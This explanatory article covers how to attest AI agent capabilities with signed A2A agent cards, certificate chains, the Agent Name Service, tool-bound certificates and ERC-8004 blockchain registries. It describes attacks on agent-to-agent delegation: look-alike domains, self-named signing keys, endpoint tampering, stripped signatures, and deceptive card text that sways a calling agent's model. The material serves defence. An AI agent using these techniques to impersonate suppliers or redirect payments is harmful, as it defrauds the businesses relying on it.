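# Cryptographic attestation of AI agent capabilities with certificates and blockchains

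## What a signed capability manifest is

A capability manifest is a machine-readable file in which the operator of an AI agent lists what the agent can do and how to reach it. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with software tools, often without a person approving each step. Agents now hand work to agents that other companies run, and they read manifests to choose which agent to use. A *signed* manifest also carries a digital signature, which lets a reader check that nobody has changed the file since the holder of a particular cryptographic key signed it. Some projects use certificates to tie that key to an organisation's name, as secure websites do. Others record the manifest, or a fingerprint of it, on a blockchain.

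A prominent manifest format is the agent card of the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025 for delegating tasks between agents. An agent card is a text file in JSON, a common format for structured data. The publisher can put it at a fixed path on its own web domain, where other agents can find it. As Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, the protocol treats the agent behind the card as opaque, so the caller cannot see its model, tools, memory or plans. The caller receives only the card and, later, the task's status and results.

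*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes how a calling agent chooses another agent for a task. The calling agent fetches the cards of one or more candidates, gives their free text to its own language model, decides which agent to use, and sends the task. No human reviews the cards, so whatever the publisher wrote in the description fields can influence the decision before the chosen agent has done anything.

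### The invoicing agent

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), a draft design for registering agents under domain names, describes a company whose payment agent receives an instruction to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. Something on the network matches that description, and the payment agent must decide whether to send it the money.

Suppose the supplier is a parts maker named Northfield (the name and details are invented) and its manifest looks like this:

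```json
{
  "name": "Northfield Invoicing Agent",
  "description": "Handles invoices for Northfield Components.",
  "version": "1.4.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "protocolBinding": "GRPC",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0",
      "url": "agents.northfield.example:443" }
  ],
  "skills": [
    { "id": "issue-invoice",
      "name": "Issue invoice",
      "description": "Sends an invoice with amount, due date and bank details.",
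      "tags": ["invoice"] },
    { "id": "confirm-payment",
      "name": "Confirm payment",
      "description": "Matches an incoming payment to an open invoice.",
      "tags": ["invoice", "payment"] }
  ]
}
```

The five top-level fields are those of Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, a trimmed version of the A2A card. The full card in version 1.0 of the protocol has 14 fields, eight of them required. The `url` field and the skills matter most for the payment. The `url` field gives the endpoint address to which the payment agent will send its messages, and an agent reads the skills to decide whether to send work there. Somebody at Northfield typed the skill description "Matches an incoming payment to an open invoice", and nothing in the format connects it to any code. The bank details are not in the file and will come later from whatever system answers at that address.

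### Declared capability, tested capability and behaviour

Declared capability is what the manifest lists, here issuing invoices and confirming payments. Tested capability is what the agent did in a stated test under stated conditions. For example, in March an auditor might have given version 1.4.0 a thousand old payments to match, of which it got 970 right. Behaviour is what the agent does in actual use, such as how it handles this $50,000 invoice today, after any changes Northfield has made since March.

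A test result gives the payment agent more evidence than a declaration does, but it has a limited scope and becomes outdated. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes reporting such results in a document with a validity period and a machine-readable list of events that void it. Those events ordinarily include use in a new operating domain, a higher-stakes class of actions, the removal of a critical control, new access, new ways to delegate work to other agents, and a change of model or surrounding software that could alter the tested behaviour. A new underlying model could be enough to void the document for Northfield's agent, even though the 970 would still be accurate for March.

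Northfield can sign its own manifest, and the auditor can sign the test result. Each signed document is an *attestation*, a statement signed by an identified party that something about an agent is true. The party that signs is the *issuer*, and the party that checks the attestation before relying on it (here, the payment agent) is the *verifier*. An issuer can sign only a prediction or a promise about the agent's future behaviour.

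### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash function turns a file of nearly any size into a short string of fixed length, called the file's *hash*. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 256 bits, which software usually displays as 64 characters. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, gives the hashes of the single characters "1" and "2". The first starts with 6b86b273 and the second with d4735e3a, and the remaining characters are no more alike. Changing one digit of the port number in Northfield's manifest changes the manifest's hash just as thoroughly.

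It is infeasible to find a file that produces a given hash, or to find two files with the same hash. Yaga and colleagues estimate that finding two such files would take about 2^128 attempts, which would have taken the entire Bitcoin network of 2015, at 300 quadrillion hashes per second, roughly 36 trillion years. Anyone who gets the manifest's hash from a source they trust can therefore use it as a fingerprint to check whether a copy matches the original.

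The trouble is that an attacker who can replace the manifest can often replace the hash beside it too. Digital signatures deal with this by means of a *key pair*, two mathematically related values. Northfield keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone, and nobody can feasibly compute the first from the second. To sign, Northfield's software hashes the manifest and combines the hash with the private key. Write *m* for the manifest, *H* for the hash function, and *sk* and *pk* for the private and public keys:

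signature = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*m*))

The payment agent receives the signature along with some copy of the manifest, *m′*, which may or may not be the original. It hashes the copy itself and runs

Verify(*pk*, *H*(*m′*), signature) → valid or invalid

Unless someone has broken the algorithm or stolen the key, verification returns "valid" only when *m′* is the same as *m* and *pk* matches the private key that signed *m*. The signer and verifier first put the JSON into one standard layout, because a stray space would otherwise change the hash. A2A cards have an optional field for such signatures.

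Only the holder of the private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. Introductions to the subject, including Yaga and colleagues', often describe signing as encryption with the private key, which loosely fits some older algorithms but hardly fits the elliptic-curve ones in common use. Chen, Moody and colleagues note in *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US federal standard for these algorithms, that the recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence of who signed. If Northfield later denied having published the manifest, the paying company could present the signature in court. All of this depends on the private key staying private, since a thief who copies it can make signatures that pass the same check.

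### Certificate chains

So the payment agent needs Northfield's public key and evidence that the key belongs to Northfield. If the key comes from the same server as the manifest, an impostor can supply both.

A certificate is a signed document that binds a public key to a name or other attributes. Certification authorities (CAs) issue certificates, and the system of authorities, certificates and rules is called *public-key infrastructure* (PKI), as IEEE's *Digital signatures* describes. The payment agent's software comes with a list of "root" authorities whose keys it trusts. A root authority signs the certificate of an intermediate authority, the intermediate authority signs Northfield's certificate, and Northfield signs the manifest. The payment agent checks the manifest with Northfield's key, Northfield's certificate with the intermediate authority's key, and the intermediate authority's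 certificate with the root key. If every signature is valid, the payment agent accepts that Northfield's key belongs to the name in the certificate.

Domain-validated certificates, the most common kind on the web, prove only that someone controls a domain. The attacker whom Courtney and colleagues describe registers a domain that resembles the supplier's and obtains a valid certificate for it. Authorities also issue certificates after checking the organisation itself, but operators rarely use those for agent endpoints. With a domain-validated certificate, the payment agent may reliably learn that it has reached northfield-invoices.example and still not know whether that domain is connected to Northfield.

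### Blockchains and smart contracts

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers each keep a copy of and add to, usually without a central authority. The computers group new entries into blocks, and each block contains the hash of the previous block's header. If someone alters an old entry, that block's hash changes and no longer matches the hash stored in the next block, so the other computers can detect the alteration and reject it. The computers also need a rule for who adds the next block. Under *proof of work*, they compete to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computation. Under *proof of stake*, a participant's chance of being chosen rises with the amount of currency they have locked up. Anyone can take part in a *permissionless* blockchain, while an owner or a consortium controls who may add blocks to a *permissioned* one.

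Whoever submits an entry to a blockchain also signs it with a private key. Northfield could record the hash of its manifest on a blockchain, and the payment agent could compare it with the hash of the manifest it received. A match would show that the holder of a particular account key recorded the hash of this exact manifest, and roughly when, but not which company holds the account. People can open accounts on a permissionless blockchain without identifying themselves, so the payment agent would still need another way to link the account to Northfield.

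Yaga and colleagues point out that blockchains are not strictly immutable, though people often call them that. A longer competing chain can displace the newest blocks, and an attacker with most of the block-producing resources can rewrite older ones at great expense. Users can also agree to switch to a new version of the chain. Most Ethereum users did so in 2016, after an attacker took $50 million from a program on the blockchain, and the new version gave the money back.

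The program in that episode was a *smart contract*, which is code that users deploy on a blockchain and the network's computers run. The computers must all get the same result. A smart contract could keep a table of agents with the hash of each one's manifest, and let only the account that created a row change it. ERC-8004, a specification for agent registries on Ethereum, builds on contracts of this general kind. Because the computers must all get the same result, a contract cannot fetch information from outside the blockchain. For example, it cannot call Northfield's agent to check whether the agent matches payments to invoices. A person or another program has to supply that information, and Yaga and colleagues warn that the network may have no way to tell whether it is true.

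Courtney and colleagues leave two more techniques for future versions of ANS, both aimed at the running software. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that can sign a report of the code it has loaded. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it.

### Four questions about one payment

The decision about the $50,000 involves four questions of trust, and each can be answered wrongly even when the other three are answered correctly.

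| Question for the payment agent | Failure | How it could happen with Northfield |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone altered the manifest? | Tampering | An attacker changes the `url` field and leaves everything else alone |
| Who published it? | Impersonation | A stranger publishes a convincing manifest from a look-alike domain |
| Does it describe the software now running? | Capability drift | Northfield replaces the model, and the manifest still reads 1.4.0 |
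| Will that software behave well? | A false or incomplete claim by the real publisher | Northfield lists payment matching that its agent cannot do, or omits that the agent passes bank data to another firm |

A signature by itself addresses tampering and, if the payment agent has a key it can trust, impersonation.

Besides redirecting a payment, an altered card can drop a login requirement or advertise capabilities that the real agent lacks, according to AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building agents. A signature exposes any such edit, provided the payment agent requires one. If the agent also accepts unsigned manifests, the attacker can delete the signature.

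An impersonator's signature can be valid, because the stranger at the look-alike domain signs with their own key. The check can expose the impersonation if the payment agent already holds Northfield's key, or can follow a certificate chain to a name it knows to be Northfield's. In the second part of the A2A guide, Ghumare therefore separates verifying the signature from the later decision about whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

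Capability drift can happen without an attacker. Courtney and colleagues give the case of a legitimate supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model, while its certificate stays valid and its endpoint stays online. *ProbeID* (2026) recorded something close to this by repeatedly sending the same requests to tools on 16 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. In all ten rounds from day 22 onward, the same seven tools behaved differently from how they had at the start of the study, though no server's recorded version number had changed. The problem is older than AI agents. *SoK* (2026), a study of security certification under the international Common Criteria scheme, notes that a certificate covers one exact version of a product, so customers must choose between installing a security patch that isn't covered and running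 certified code with a known hole.

A manifest can be unaltered and signed with the real publisher's key and still be untrue. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues state that a correctly signed card may still contain deceptive claims about capabilities. Even an honest manifest doesn't rule out a bad outcome. Every line of Northfield's manifest could be accurate and the agent could still bill the same order twice, because "issues invoices" describes a function, not how well or how honestly the agent performs it. Courtney and colleagues describe the same limit in their own system, in which the authority that registers an agent answers the question "Who are you?" but does not evaluate whether the agent is well governed or well behaved.

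## Specifications for signing manifests with certificates

What a signature proves depends on what the signer had to include. Three recent designs for agents cover progressively more. The signature on an A2A agent card covers the text of the card. The Agent Name Service ties an agent to a domain name and a version number, and keeps a dated public record of both. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a certificate that also covers the agent's tools and their permissions, and becomes invalid when any of them changes.

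### Signing an A2A agent card

According to Ghumare, version 0.3 of the A2A protocol added the signature field, and version 1.0 added exact rules for producing and checking a signature. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* still lets operators publish unsigned cards and only recommends that callers verify at least one signature before trusting a card.

AG2's documentation distinguishes a card's signature from the check that callers already make on a server's certificate when they connect over HTTPS. HTTPS authenticates a connection, whereas the signature stays with the card after a registry has passed it on or a caller has saved it to disk. If the payment agent gets Northfield's card from a third party's catalogue, the HTTPS certificate it sees belongs to the catalogue.

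Before signing, Northfield's software converts the card to a standard "canonical" form, defined by RFC 8785 in the document series of the internet standards body IETF. The result is still readable JSON, with sorted keys, numbers and strings written in one fixed way, and no spare whitespace.

Northfield's software then writes a short header in a format called JSON Web Signature (RFC 7515):

```json
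{ "alg": "ES256",
  "typ": "JOSE",
  "kid": "key-1",
  "jku": "https://northfield.example/agent/jwks.json" }
```

Here `alg` names the signature algorithm, `kid` identifies the key, and `jku` is an optional link to a file of public keys, called a key set. The software encodes the header and the canonical card in base64url, which writes any data as plain letters, digits and a couple of symbols, and joins them with a full stop:

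*m* = base64url(header) + "." + base64url(canonical card)

It signs *m* with Northfield's private key and puts the header and the signature in the card's `signatures` field. The canonical card omits that field because a signature can't cover itself.

To verify the card, the payment agent extracts the signature, gets the public key by following `kid` and `jku` or from its own store, rebuilds *m* from the card it received, and checks the signature against *m* with that key. AG2 adds that the caller should keep its own list of acceptable algorithms and never simply accept the one named in `alg`, because an attacker can write the header too.

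Neither the header's standard fields nor the specification's sample card includes a date. Somebody could therefore serve last year's Northfield card again, even though it lists a server that Northfield has since given up. Its signature would still pass as long as the payment agent accepts the key.

### Cards that name their own keys

The `jku` link is convenient, but a verifier that trusts whatever key it points to can accept a forged card. Suppose the stranger at northfield-invoices.example copies Northfield's card and changes the `url` field to their own server. They generate a key pair, publish the public key on their own domain, and sign the card with a `jku` that points there. The payment agent follows the link, downloads the stranger's key, and finds the signature valid.

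That answer is correct, but the stranger wrote both the card and the key file, so the payment agent learns nothing about Northfield from the match.

The payment agent needs a connection to Northfield that the card's author did not supply. The specification lets callers keep a store of keys for providers they know. If Northfield gave its public key to the payment agent's company when the two signed their supply contract, the stranger's card fails verification. A link to the keys also has some value when it points to a domain the payment agent already associates with Northfield, because the HTTPS certificate then shows that the holder of that domain served the keys.

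But the specification's verification steps do not check the link's domain, so the paying company's developers have to add that check. In AG2's toolkit, the developer likewise writes the function that chooses the key. A function that downloads the key from whatever URL `jku` contains would accept the stranger's key.

### How an honest signature can fail

A verifier can also reject an unaltered card because of *default values*, the values a program assumes when a field is missing, such as false, zero or an empty list. A program may treat a card with `"streaming": false` and a card with no `streaming` field as the same. But the two give different bytes, so the signer and the verifier must agree on which fields to keep.

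The specification requires keeping required fields even when they hold a default value, keeping optional fields that the publisher set explicitly, and removing other fields that hold default values. But its step-by-step instructions for signing and verifying omit the exceptions and only say to remove properties with default values.

Suppose Northfield's card states explicitly that the agent does not stream its results. Reduced to two fields, the canonical card under the detailed rule is

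```json
{"capabilities":{"streaming":false},"name":"Northfield Invoicing Agent"}
```

A programmer who followed only the short instruction could produce

```json
{"capabilities":{},"name":"Northfield Invoicing Agent"}
```

If Northfield signs one of these and the payment agent checks the other, verification fails.

The A2A project's own Python toolkit had a fault of this kind until the project merged a correction on 20 February 2026. *fix(core): preserve legitimate falsy values in _clean_empty* (cchinchilla-dev, 2026) reported that the toolkit's clean-up function removed every value that Python treats as false, including zero and an explicit `streaming=False`. A card signed before the correction and checked after it would presumably fail, because the two versions of the toolkit produce different bytes from it.

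The corrected function still removes empty strings and empty lists, but the specification's worked example for version 1.0 keeps an empty `description` and an empty `skills` list because both fields are required. A toolkit with only the February correction would therefore still handle such a card differently from the specification. Programmers in other languages can make the opposite mistake of keeping empty fields that should be removed. Go's standard JSON encoder, for example, writes empty fields unless the programmer marks each one for omission.

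These failures are hard to diagnose. AG2's toolkit gives the same error for an altered card, a wrong key and an algorithm that the caller doesn't accept, and a disagreement about default values would look like an altered card. AG2's server software won't start if it would have to change a capability field after the operator has signed the card, which prevents AG2 from causing one such failure itself. AG2 also advises callers to stop whenever a check fails. I expect that advice to be hard to follow in a company whose honest suppliers keep failing the check, and switching the check off would bring back the attack in which someone deletes the signature.

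### The Agent Name Service

A verifier of A2A cards has to find its own link between a key and a company. The Agent Name Service (ANS) supplies part of that link by tying every agent to a domain name. The original 2025 proposal was largely conceptual, with agent names made of six components. In version 2, Courtney and colleagues cut the name to a fixed prefix, a version and a host, so Northfield's agent becomes `ans://v1.4.0.agents.northfield.example`. Registration works like this:

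1. Northfield sends a *registration authority* the domain, the version number, at least one endpoint and a request for an identity certificate. It can attach the content of its agent card.
2. The authority checks that Northfield controls the domain. It gives Northfield a value to publish, either in the domain's DNS records or on its web server, and then looks for the value there. (DNS is the system that translates domain names into network addresses.)
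3. The authority obtains two certificates for Northfield, or accepts a server certificate that Northfield already has.
4. The authority hashes the card's content, if Northfield attached it, and sends a signed record of the registration to a transparency log. Nobody can undo this step.
5. Northfield installs the certificates and publishes DNS records that point to its card and to its entry in the log.

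The *server certificate* comes from a public certification authority and names only the domain, agents.northfield.example. The *identity certificate* names the full `ans://` address, including the version. Industry rules forbid public authorities from putting such an address in a server certificate, so a private authority issues the identity certificate. Verifiers must install that authority's root key before they can check the identity certificate.

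Every change to the agent's software or capabilities requires a new version number and a new registration. If version 1.5.0 is faulty, Northfield has to restore the old code under a new number, such as 1.5.1, and register that, because it can't return to its old registration. Courtney and colleagues propose a software kit that reduces this process to one command, since few developers would otherwise go through it for a one-line fix.

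In the draft's handshake, the caller presents its identity certificate and the agent that receives the call presents its server certificate. The server certificate stays the same from one version to the next, and Northfield may keep an old and a new version active for as long as it likes. During that time, when the payment agent calls Northfield, it can confirm that it has reached a registered domain, but it can't tell from the server certificate which version is answering.

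### What the log adds

The transparency log arranges its entries in a *Merkle tree*, a structure of hashes that lets anyone check for one entry without downloading the rest. Take a log with four entries, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, where *c* is Northfield's registration. The log's software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, until one *root* hash remains:

root = *H*( *H*(*H*(*a*), *H*(*b*)), *H*(*H*(*c*), *H*(*d*)) )

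The log's operator signs the root. To prove that *c* is in the log, the operator sends the payment agent only *H*(*d*) and the combined hash of *a* and *b*. The payment agent hashes *c* itself, combines the result with those two values and compares the outcome with the signed root. If *c* differed by even one character, the roots would not match.

The number of hashes in such a proof grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so a proof for a log of a billion registrations needs about 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte. A second kind of proof compares an earlier root with a later one and shows that the operator has only added entries in between. If Northfield registers version 1.4.0 in March and the operator removes the entry in June, the comparison will fail for anyone who kept the March root.

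The draft groups the payment agent's checks into tiers:

| Tier | Check that it adds | What the payment agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | The server certificate leads back to a public authority | The server belongs to whoever controls agents.northfield.example |
| Silver | The certificate's hash matches one in a signed DNS record | The domain's holder published this certificate, so one that an authority issued by mistake would fail |
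| Gold | The log contains the registration | Someone registered this version on this domain at a recorded time |

A tier describes what a caller checked on one occasion, so two callers can reach different tiers with the same agent. Silver requires the domain to use DNSSEC, which signs DNS records. Without it, the caller falls back to Bronze. If a caller can't reach the log, it drops from Gold to Silver and records the downgrade. An attacker who can block the payment agent's connection to the log could therefore weaken the check, unless the paying company requires Gold for large payments. Northfield can reduce this risk by attaching a signed receipt from the log to its card. The payment agent can verify the receipt without contacting the log.

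### What an ANS registration proves

Courtney and colleagues state that the domain check, the versioned certificates and the log together prove "which version was declared and when." This is useful if Northfield later disputes which version it had registered on the day of the payment, because the paying company has a dated record that Northfield can't rewrite.

ANS doesn't solve the problem of look-alike domains that the draft begins with. A stranger can register northfield-invoices.example, because the minimum registration requires only a domain, a version, an endpoint and a certificate request. Since the stranger controls that domain, their agent can pass the Bronze, Silver and Gold checks. The payment agent must either already know that Northfield's domain is northfield.example or have evidence about the organisation. ANS optionally supports such evidence, including a certificate issued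 after checks on the company and a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard company code that the payment agent could compare with its supplier records. Northfield can also search the log for registrations that resemble its own name.

Registration also does not show that version 1.4.0 is the software now running. The draft provides for monitoring services that compare an agent's live DNS records, card and data formats with what the authority recorded, but these comparisons do not cover the model or the code. If Northfield replaces its model without registering the change, it breaks the rule about new versions, but its agent still passes every Gold check.

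Attaching the card's content is optional, so the manifest may be missing from the record. When an operator does attach it, a monitor can use the hash to detect later edits to the published card. A fuller version of the card can also list documents from outside parties, each with an issuer, a hash and usually an expiry date. Northfield could list its auditor's March test result there. The draft's example includes a security audit from an outside firm and a list of software components whose issuer is "self", so a verifier has to check who issued each document as well as whether it is present.

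The log's guarantees also assume that the registration authority and the log's operator do not collude. Courtney and colleagues concede that the two could forge a record together, and that one company may run both. Their main remedy is to publish the log's root hash on an outside ledger that neither controls.

ANS remains a proposal. The April 2026 text by Courtney and colleagues was an individual submission without the backing of an IETF working group. Such drafts are valid for six months at most, and this one was set to expire on 15 October 2026. Development has moved towards the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. *GoDaddy Pledges to Submit ANS Service to Linux Foundation* reported that the domain registrar GoDaddy, where Courtney works, had promised to contribute an implementation. On 23 June the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it intended to launch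 ANS as an open standard. A month earlier it had launched DNS-AID, a related project for finding agents through DNS.

### Certificates that cover an agent's tools

An ANS registration stays valid when Northfield gives its agent a new tool and doesn't report it. Zhou calls this *silent capability escalation*. In his example, an agent certified to write code and run tests adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its name, key and own program have not changed, so a certificate that covers only those still passes verification.

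Zhou's answer is to put the tools in the certificate. A *capability-bound certificate* extends the ordinary web certificate format and contains the agent's identity and public key, the identity of its issuer, the model's provider and version, a list of tools, limits on what the agent may do and delegate, a statement of how reproducible its outputs are, and start and end dates. For each tool *i*, the list has an identifier *sid*, a version *ver*, a hash *h* and a set of permissions *P*. The issuer puts the whole list into canonical form and hashes it:

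*H*_cert = SHA-256(canonical({(*sid*ᵢ, *ver*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ, *P*ᵢ)}))

When the agent requests access at time *t*, the verifier applies the same hash function to the agent's current tools to get *H*(*t*), and allows access only if *H*(*t*) = *H*_cert. Any difference blocks the agent until a person or an organisation reauthorises it. This is stricter than ANS, where an operator who forgets to register a change keeps a valid registration.

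Suppose Northfield's agent has a program that writes invoices, a program that reads the company's ledger, and a connection to a bank's payment service. The first two are open source, and the bank keeps its own code private. The hash responds to some changes and not to others:

| What happens | Tool hash | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Northfield adds a web browser | Changes | The list has a new entry |
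| Northfield edits the invoice program but keeps its version number | Changes | For open-source tools, *h* covers the source code |
| Northfield lets the ledger program write as well as read | Changes | The list includes permissions |
| The bank rewrites its service behind the same interface | Stays the same | For closed-source tools, *h* covers only the public description |
| Northfield replaces the language model | Stays the same | The model is in a separate field of the certificate |
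| A customer's message contains hidden instructions | Stays the same | The hash leaves out conversations and memory |

The bank's case matters most in practice, because many agents depend on services whose code they can't see. For these services, Zhou hashes only the name, version and interface description, so a provider can change everything behind the interface without invalidating the certificate. *ProbeID* recorded tools whose behaviour changed while their version numbers stayed the same, which suggests that such changes happen without anyone intending an attack.

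The tool hash also doesn't detect a replaced model, which is the example of capability drift that worries Courtney and colleagues. The certificate names a model, but the check at access time compares only the tools. Zhou relies on separate methods to detect a substituted model, such as a report from a trusted execution environment or replay verification, in which a verifier reruns the declared model on recorded inputs and compares the outputs.

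The last row of the table follows from a distinction that underlies Zhou's whole design. Tools determine which actions an agent can take and rarely change, while conversations and stored preferences determine which of those actions it chooses and change all the time. A certificate would be useless if it lapsed with every new message. The drawback is that an agent with exactly the certified tools can still misuse them.

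### Checking the certificate and delegating work

Say that the paying company will release its payment records only to agents with a suitable certificate. Zhou's procedure has the verifier check four things in order:

- Every signature in the chain of certificates is valid, the chain starts from a trusted root, and each certificate's limits are narrower than its issuer's.
- The hash of the agent's current tools matches the hash in the certificate.
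- The agent's limits allow access to records this sensitive.
- Nobody has revoked the certificate.

Failing any one of them means refusal. An operator can deliver the certificate, its chain and the tool hash in an optional extension field of an A2A agent card.

The second check depends on where the verifier gets the list of current tools. If the paying company controls the software through which the agent calls its tools, it can compile the list itself. But Northfield's agent runs on Northfield's computers, so a dishonest operator could send the certified list while the agent uses a longer one, and the hashes would still match. The certificate lets someone who can observe the agent's tools detect a change, but in dealings between companies that is usually the operator.

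The rule about narrower limits governs delegation. Northfield's agent may issue a certificate to a helper agent, but each limit has to satisfy a condition:

- sensitivity of accessible records: helper ≤ parent
- remaining levels of delegation: helper < parent
- permitted models: helper's set ⊆ parent's set
- rate of requests: helper ≤ parent

If Northfield's agent may delegate two levels down and make 60 requests a minute, its helper may delegate at most one level down and make no more than 60 requests a minute. The number of levels must fall at every step, so the chain must end. An attacker who takes over the helper can't use it to create an agent with more access than the helper had. Agents also can't issue certificates to people or companies, so every agent in the chain has a person or an organisation above it.

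These four conditions don't cover the tool list. As Zhou defines the delegation rule, a helper could meet all four and still have a tool that its parent lacks. The helper's own certificate would list that tool, so a verifier who reads the list can object.

### Showing only part of a manifest

A verifier needs the full list of tools to recompute the tool hash, but a company may not want every caller to know which tools it uses. *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026) proposes an agent card whose holder can reveal some fields and withhold others. The registry that issues the card combines the name and value of each field that can stay hidden with a random *salt*, hashes the result, and signs a card that contains the hashes in place of those fields. The salt stops callers from guessing a hidden field by hashing likely values. To reveal its skills, Northfield's agent sends the salt and the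 original text, and the payment agent checks that they produce the signed hash. Northfield's agent also signs a message addressed to that caller and no more than five minutes old, to prove that it holds the key named in the card and hasn't copied another agent's card.

The draft's worked example hashes the whole list of skills as one field, so Northfield could not reveal "issue invoice" and hide "confirm payment" on the same card. According to the draft, callers can't link separate presentations of a card to one agent, yet every card openly shows an agent identifier that must stay the same across cards from the same registry. The issuer also hashes the encoded text, while the verification steps call for hashing the decoded text, so a program that followed both literally would reject valid cards. The draft has since expired, and Nandakumar and Jennings have replaced it with a new one called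 SD-Card.

For capability-bound certificates, Zhou uses *BBS+ signatures*, which let an agent prove statements about signed data without showing the data. The issuer signs the certificate's contents as a list of separate values. The agent then proves in zero knowledge that it has a valid signature on the whole list, that the values it reveals are in the list, and that the hidden ones meet some condition. For example, Northfield could prove that its model is one of three the paying company has approved, without revealing which one. These proofs take longer to check than ordinary signatures, so Zhou recommends them mainly for dealings between companies. With either method, the payment agent can confirm that Northfield's agent has the tools it reveals but can't rule out others, such as one that forwards bank details elsewhere.

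### Agents that start other agents

Northfield's agent might start a temporary helper for each invoice and shut it down a few seconds later. ANS would suit such helpers poorly, since its target for activating a registration is a median of just under two minutes. *A2A Trust* (Trujillo, 2026), a draft that expires on 8 March 2027, covers agents spawned by other agents. It includes a sequence of checks for validating a spawned agent, a constraint on the agent's scope, audit requirements and a format for recording its origin. It also requires two signatures on policies that can change over time. Under Zhou's scheme, the parent agent would issue the helper's certificate, within the limits of its own certificate.

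## Specifications for blockchain registries of agents

The Agent Name Service and Zhou's certificates both need an organisation to decide whom to register or certify. A blockchain registry replaces that organisation with a smart contract that anyone can call. *ERC-8004* is an Ethereum standard for such registries. It launched on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026).

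### Pointers and files

Storing data on a blockchain is expensive, so for each agent ERC-8004's identity contract keeps little more than a number, an owner and a pointer. The pointer leads to a *registration file* in JSON, which describes the agent and lists its services. If one of the services uses A2A, its entry links to the agent card. Northfield's manifest is then two links away from the blockchain:

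blockchain record → registration file → agent card

Whether an edit to the registration file leaves a trace on the blockchain depends on the kind of pointer. Xiong and colleagues found these three kinds in use, among others:

| Pointer | Where the file is | What happens if someone edits it |
|---|---|---|
| `https` | On a web server | The pointer stays the same, and the blockchain records nothing |
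| `ipfs` | On IPFS, a file-sharing network that derives a file's address from its hash | The edited file has a new address, so the owner must record a new pointer |
| `data` | Inside the pointer itself, on the blockchain | The owner must record a new pointer |

The standard allows all three. It has hash fields for the files that accompany feedback and validation results, but not for the registration file.

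Suppose Northfield uses an `https` pointer, and an intruder on its web server changes the A2A link in the agent's file to point to their own machine. The agent's number, owner, pointer and ratings stay the same. The payment agent looks up an agent with a good record, follows the pointer to the file, and then follows the link to the intruder's machine. If the blockchain also held the file's hash, the payment agent would find that the file no longer matches it.

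An `ipfs` pointer would prevent this edit. But if the registration file links to the agent card by an ordinary web address, the intruder can edit the card instead. The payment agent would catch that only if the card was signed with a key the agent already had, or if the registration file included the card's hash. Northfield could also publish a hash on the blockchain, because the identity contract lets owners attach extra named values to an agent, but the payment agent would then need to know which name to look for.

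Ethereum's *Minimal Agent Registry*, a separate draft, stores all of an agent's metadata on the blockchain, so there is no outside file to edit. The operator can still change the software behind the endpoint.

### Identity in ERC-8004

The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) tied each agent to a web domain, as ANS does. A smart contract can't look at a website, so the draft left users to check that the domain and the agent belonged together. A participant in the *ERC-8004* thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum asked what would happen if a stranger registered a domain in the contract before its owner did. The contract would have to reject the owner's registration or list two agents under one domain, but the draft had a function meant to return a single agent for each domain.

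The deployed version does not use the domain. Each agent is a token under ERC-721, the Ethereum standard for unique tokens, or NFTs. Northfield calls the contract's `register` function and receives the next free number, such as 4127. The agent's full identifier combines that number with the blockchain and the address of the registry contract. Northfield can let other accounts manage the token. It can also sell the token, and the buyer then gets the agent's number and ratings.

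Leaving out an image and a field that identifies the format, Northfield's registration file might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Northfield Invoicing Agent",
  "description": "Handles invoices for Northfield Components.",
  "services": [
    { "name": "A2A",
      "endpoint": "https://agents.northfield.example/.well-known/agent-card.json",
      "version": "1.0" }
  ],
  "registrations": [
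    { "agentId": 4127,
      "agentRegistry": "eip155:1:{address of the registry}" }
  ],
  "supportedTrust": ["reputation"]
}
```

The `registrations` entry points back to the token (`eip155:1` means Ethereum's main network). `supportedTrust` lists the ways Northfield invites others to check its agent. If that list is empty, the agent uses the registry only so others can find it.

The contract also stores a payment address for the agent, which is initially the owner's address. The owner can change it only with a signature from the new wallet. The contract clears the address when the token is transferred, so that customers' payments don't keep going to the previous owner.

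None of this connects agent 4127 to the company Northfield. A stranger can register another agent with the same name and description and get number 4128. Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, a version of the contracts for the Filecoin blockchain, describes an optional check in which the operator publishes a file at a fixed path on its domain to show that it controls both the domain and the agent. The payment agent can use this file to verify that 4127 belongs to whoever controls northfield.example. ANS provides the same link to a domain.

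### Giving and withdrawing feedback

ERC-8004's second contract collects ratings. A client submits a number, the position of its decimal point, and up to two tags that describe what the number measures. For example, the paying company could submit 9977 with two decimal places and the tag `successRate` to report that 99.77% of its requests succeeded. The same field can hold a response time, a dollar amount or a negative return on a trade.

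The contract stores each rating's number, its tags and whether the client has withdrawn it. It writes the rest, including a link to an optional file of details and that file's hash, to the blockchain's event log, which outside programs can read but smart contracts can't. The file must identify the agent and client and give the time and rating. It can also include the task or a proof of payment. The contract never opens the file, so it accepts a rating with no evidence that the client used the agent.

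The main rules are these:

- The agent's owner, and any account that the owner has authorised to manage the agent, can't rate it.
- Any other account can.
- A client can withdraw its own rating. The contract marks the rating as withdrawn but doesn't delete it.
- Anyone can attach a response to a rating, so Northfield could answer a complaint with evidence of a refund.

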